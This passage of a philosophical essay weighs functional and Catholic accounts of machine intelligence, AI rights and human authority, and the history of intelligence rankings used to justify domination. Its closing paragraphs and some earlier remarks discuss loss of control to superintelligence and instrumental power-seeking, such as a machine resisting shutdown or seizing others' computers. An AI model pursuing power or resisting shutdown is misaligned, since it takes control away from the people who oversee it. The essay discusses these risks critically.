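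The reply succeeds when we want to predict what a machine will do. To find out whether a system could discover a flaw in a bank's software, we should test it on similar software. A reader who commented on Benanti's article points out that even if humans have souls and AI systems don't, we don't know what souls do, so we can't use them to set limits on what AI might achieve. If a lack of understanding causes mistakes, for example on unfamiliar problems, we can find them with tests and account for them in a functional definition.

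The reply also succeeds on safety, where the Church largely agrees with it. The Vatican warned in 2025 that people might lose some control over AI as models get better at learning on their own. Benanti opposes developing superintelligence unless scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public clearly consents.

In October 2026, the Pontifical Academy for Life and the American non-profit Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers to the Vatican to discuss how to keep AI under human control. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned there that leading developers are trying to create superhuman machines and admit that success would probably kill everyone. A Catholic who thinks such a machine would have no intellect has as much reason to worry as a functionalist who thinks it would be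 highly intelligent. The Church's language could still mislead people who take "cannot think" to mean "cannot do much".

### Status, authority and worth

The functionalist reply is much weaker on questions we can't answer by measuring performance, such as whether we could wrong a machine by switching it off. Hardly anyone thinks that deleting a chess program harms it, even if it can beat anyone alive, and a newborn baby matters a great deal although it solves very few problems. The answer seems to depend on whether the machine has experiences. Some functionalists think the right kind of organisation would produce experiences too, but that doesn't follow from defining intelligence as problem-solving.

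In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, his address to the researchers, Leo XIV (2026) said that machines are tools, not persons. He warned that giving them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave injured people confronting a faceless entity. This warning would have some force even if machines had feelings. Legal personhood doesn't require a mind, since companies have it.

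Benanti says that rights should belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection. Taken literally, this would exclude babies and people in comas. The Vatican says that people keep their full dignity even when they can't exercise their abilities, because God created humans in his image. Benanti's test must therefore apply to kinds of beings rather than individuals, and someone who doesn't share his faith may ask why a being's kind should matter so much. The reader who commented on his article thinks it would be unwise to torture something just because we believe it has no soul, since we might be wrong.

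Superior performance doesn't settle who should have authority either. A surgeon knows more than a patient about an operation, but the patient decides whether to have it. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, made a similar distinction in November 2026. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that he warned people could lose control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than humans in every field, and said we should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Leo insists that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must remain under effective, informed and responsible human control.

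But a machine's abilities still affect how well such a rule works. If its recommendations saved many more patients than doctors' own decisions, letting doctors overrule it would cause avoidable deaths. Informed control also becomes difficult when the people in charge can't follow the machine's reasons. A judge who approves every recommendation because she has no way to question it is in control only in name. As with Gamburd's certificates, she might know that a decision was correct and still be unable to explain it to the defendant.

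The Vatican also fears that people who equate human intelligence with AI will come to value one another by the work they can do. This is an objection to a conclusion people might draw from the functional definition, not to the definition itself. Someone can believe that intelligence is problem-solving and still believe that a person's worth doesn't depend on how well they solve problems. If it did, a machine that solved every problem better than we do would be worth more than any of us.

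### Intelligence as a claim to rule

People have often drawn that kind of conclusion about other humans. Cave argues that "intelligence" is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling someone unintelligent has often meant saying what that person was or wasn't allowed to do.

Plato's proposal that philosophers should rule was radical in Athens. Aristotle, by contrast, used his ranking of people by their share of reason to defend an existing hierarchy. He thought anyone who lacks reason is a slave by nature and better off under a master.

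According to Cave, this argument had little influence for most of the next two thousand years, because Christians valued piety above intellect and rulers claimed power by inheritance or divine right. It returned in the seventeenth century, when republicans needed an alternative to hereditary rule and European states needed a justification for conquest. Colonisers argued that other peoples were less intelligent and therefore unfit to govern themselves. European technology made the conquests possible, and Europeans then cited that technology as proof that they were more intelligent.

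Scientists later tried to support such rankings with measurements. They first used skull size, but by the mid-nineteenth century it was clear that the evidence did not support them. In 1869 Francis Galton argued that mental ability was hereditary, and he later coined the word "eugenics" for improving the human stock by selective breeding. Several of the Americans who developed IQ tests were active in the eugenics movement. One of them, Carl Brigham, used the US Army's wartime test results to rank racial groups in a 1923 book. The book contributed to much stricter immigration laws, but Brigham later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

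This history counts against the truth-grasping conception as much as the problem-solving one. In a debate with the friar Bartolomé de las Casas at Valladolid in 1550–51, before the revival Cave describes, the Spanish scholar Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda used Aristotle's theory of natural slaves to defend the conquest of the Americas. He relied on the claim that some people had less reason than others, which he could make without tests or a functional definition of intelligence.

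Cave's essay for Aeon also criticises Kant, who held that rational beings are persons and ends in themselves, while beings without reason are things we may use as means. Leo makes a similar distinction when he calls machines tools and not persons. The Vatican's view that human worth doesn't depend on any skill helps prevent people from using this distinction to exclude other humans.

### Whether the history discredits the idea

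A concept's origins don't settle whether claims that use it are true. Galton developed correlation while studying heredity, but it works just as well in a study of rainfall. Cave accepts this, and he takes no position on whether the science of general intelligence is sound.

But the history is a good reason to be careful with particular rankings. Brigham's results agreed with what many white Americans already believed about race, and he did not see his mistake until years later. People should check a ranking of minds especially carefully when those who made it benefit from the result. In AI, developers profit if customers think their models are brilliant, and professionals may want to believe their own work requires something no machine has.

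Fiction offers some support for Cave's suggestion that this history makes people fear superior machines. In H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds* (1898), the narrator compares the Martian invaders with the Europeans who attacked the people of Tasmania. Cave also cites the researcher Kate Crawford, who observed in 2016 that the loudest warnings about superintelligence came from affluent white men. He argues that they have the most to lose if a cleverer being appears, because claims to superior intelligence have long justified their position.

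Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* offers a simpler explanation for the fear, which is that everyone knows the story of rebellious machines from science fiction. Cave's explanation may also explain why writers and audiences found that story compelling. But neither explanation shows that the fear is mistaken. Miotti and Russell argue from what machines might be able to do, and the strength of their arguments doesn't depend on why people find them persuasive.

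Cave's history is more useful for examining two assumptions about a higher intelligence. One is that it would have a right to rule. Aristotle believed this about masters and slaves, but anyone who rejects it for humans has no reason to accept it for machines. According to Cave, people whose privileges depend on this belief must either give up their position to cleverer machines or abandon the belief. They can abandon it without denying that the machines are cleverer.

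The other assumption is that a higher intelligence would want to rule. *The Selfish Machine* accepts that other minds could surpass ours, and considers the threat they would pose if they had "a human-like desire for domination". Humans evolved in competition for food, mates and status, and a machine with a different history might have no such desire.

Even so, a machine might seek power as a means to another goal. Bostrom and others have pointed out that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve if the machine is switched off. A machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi could calculate more of them if it took over everyone else's computers.
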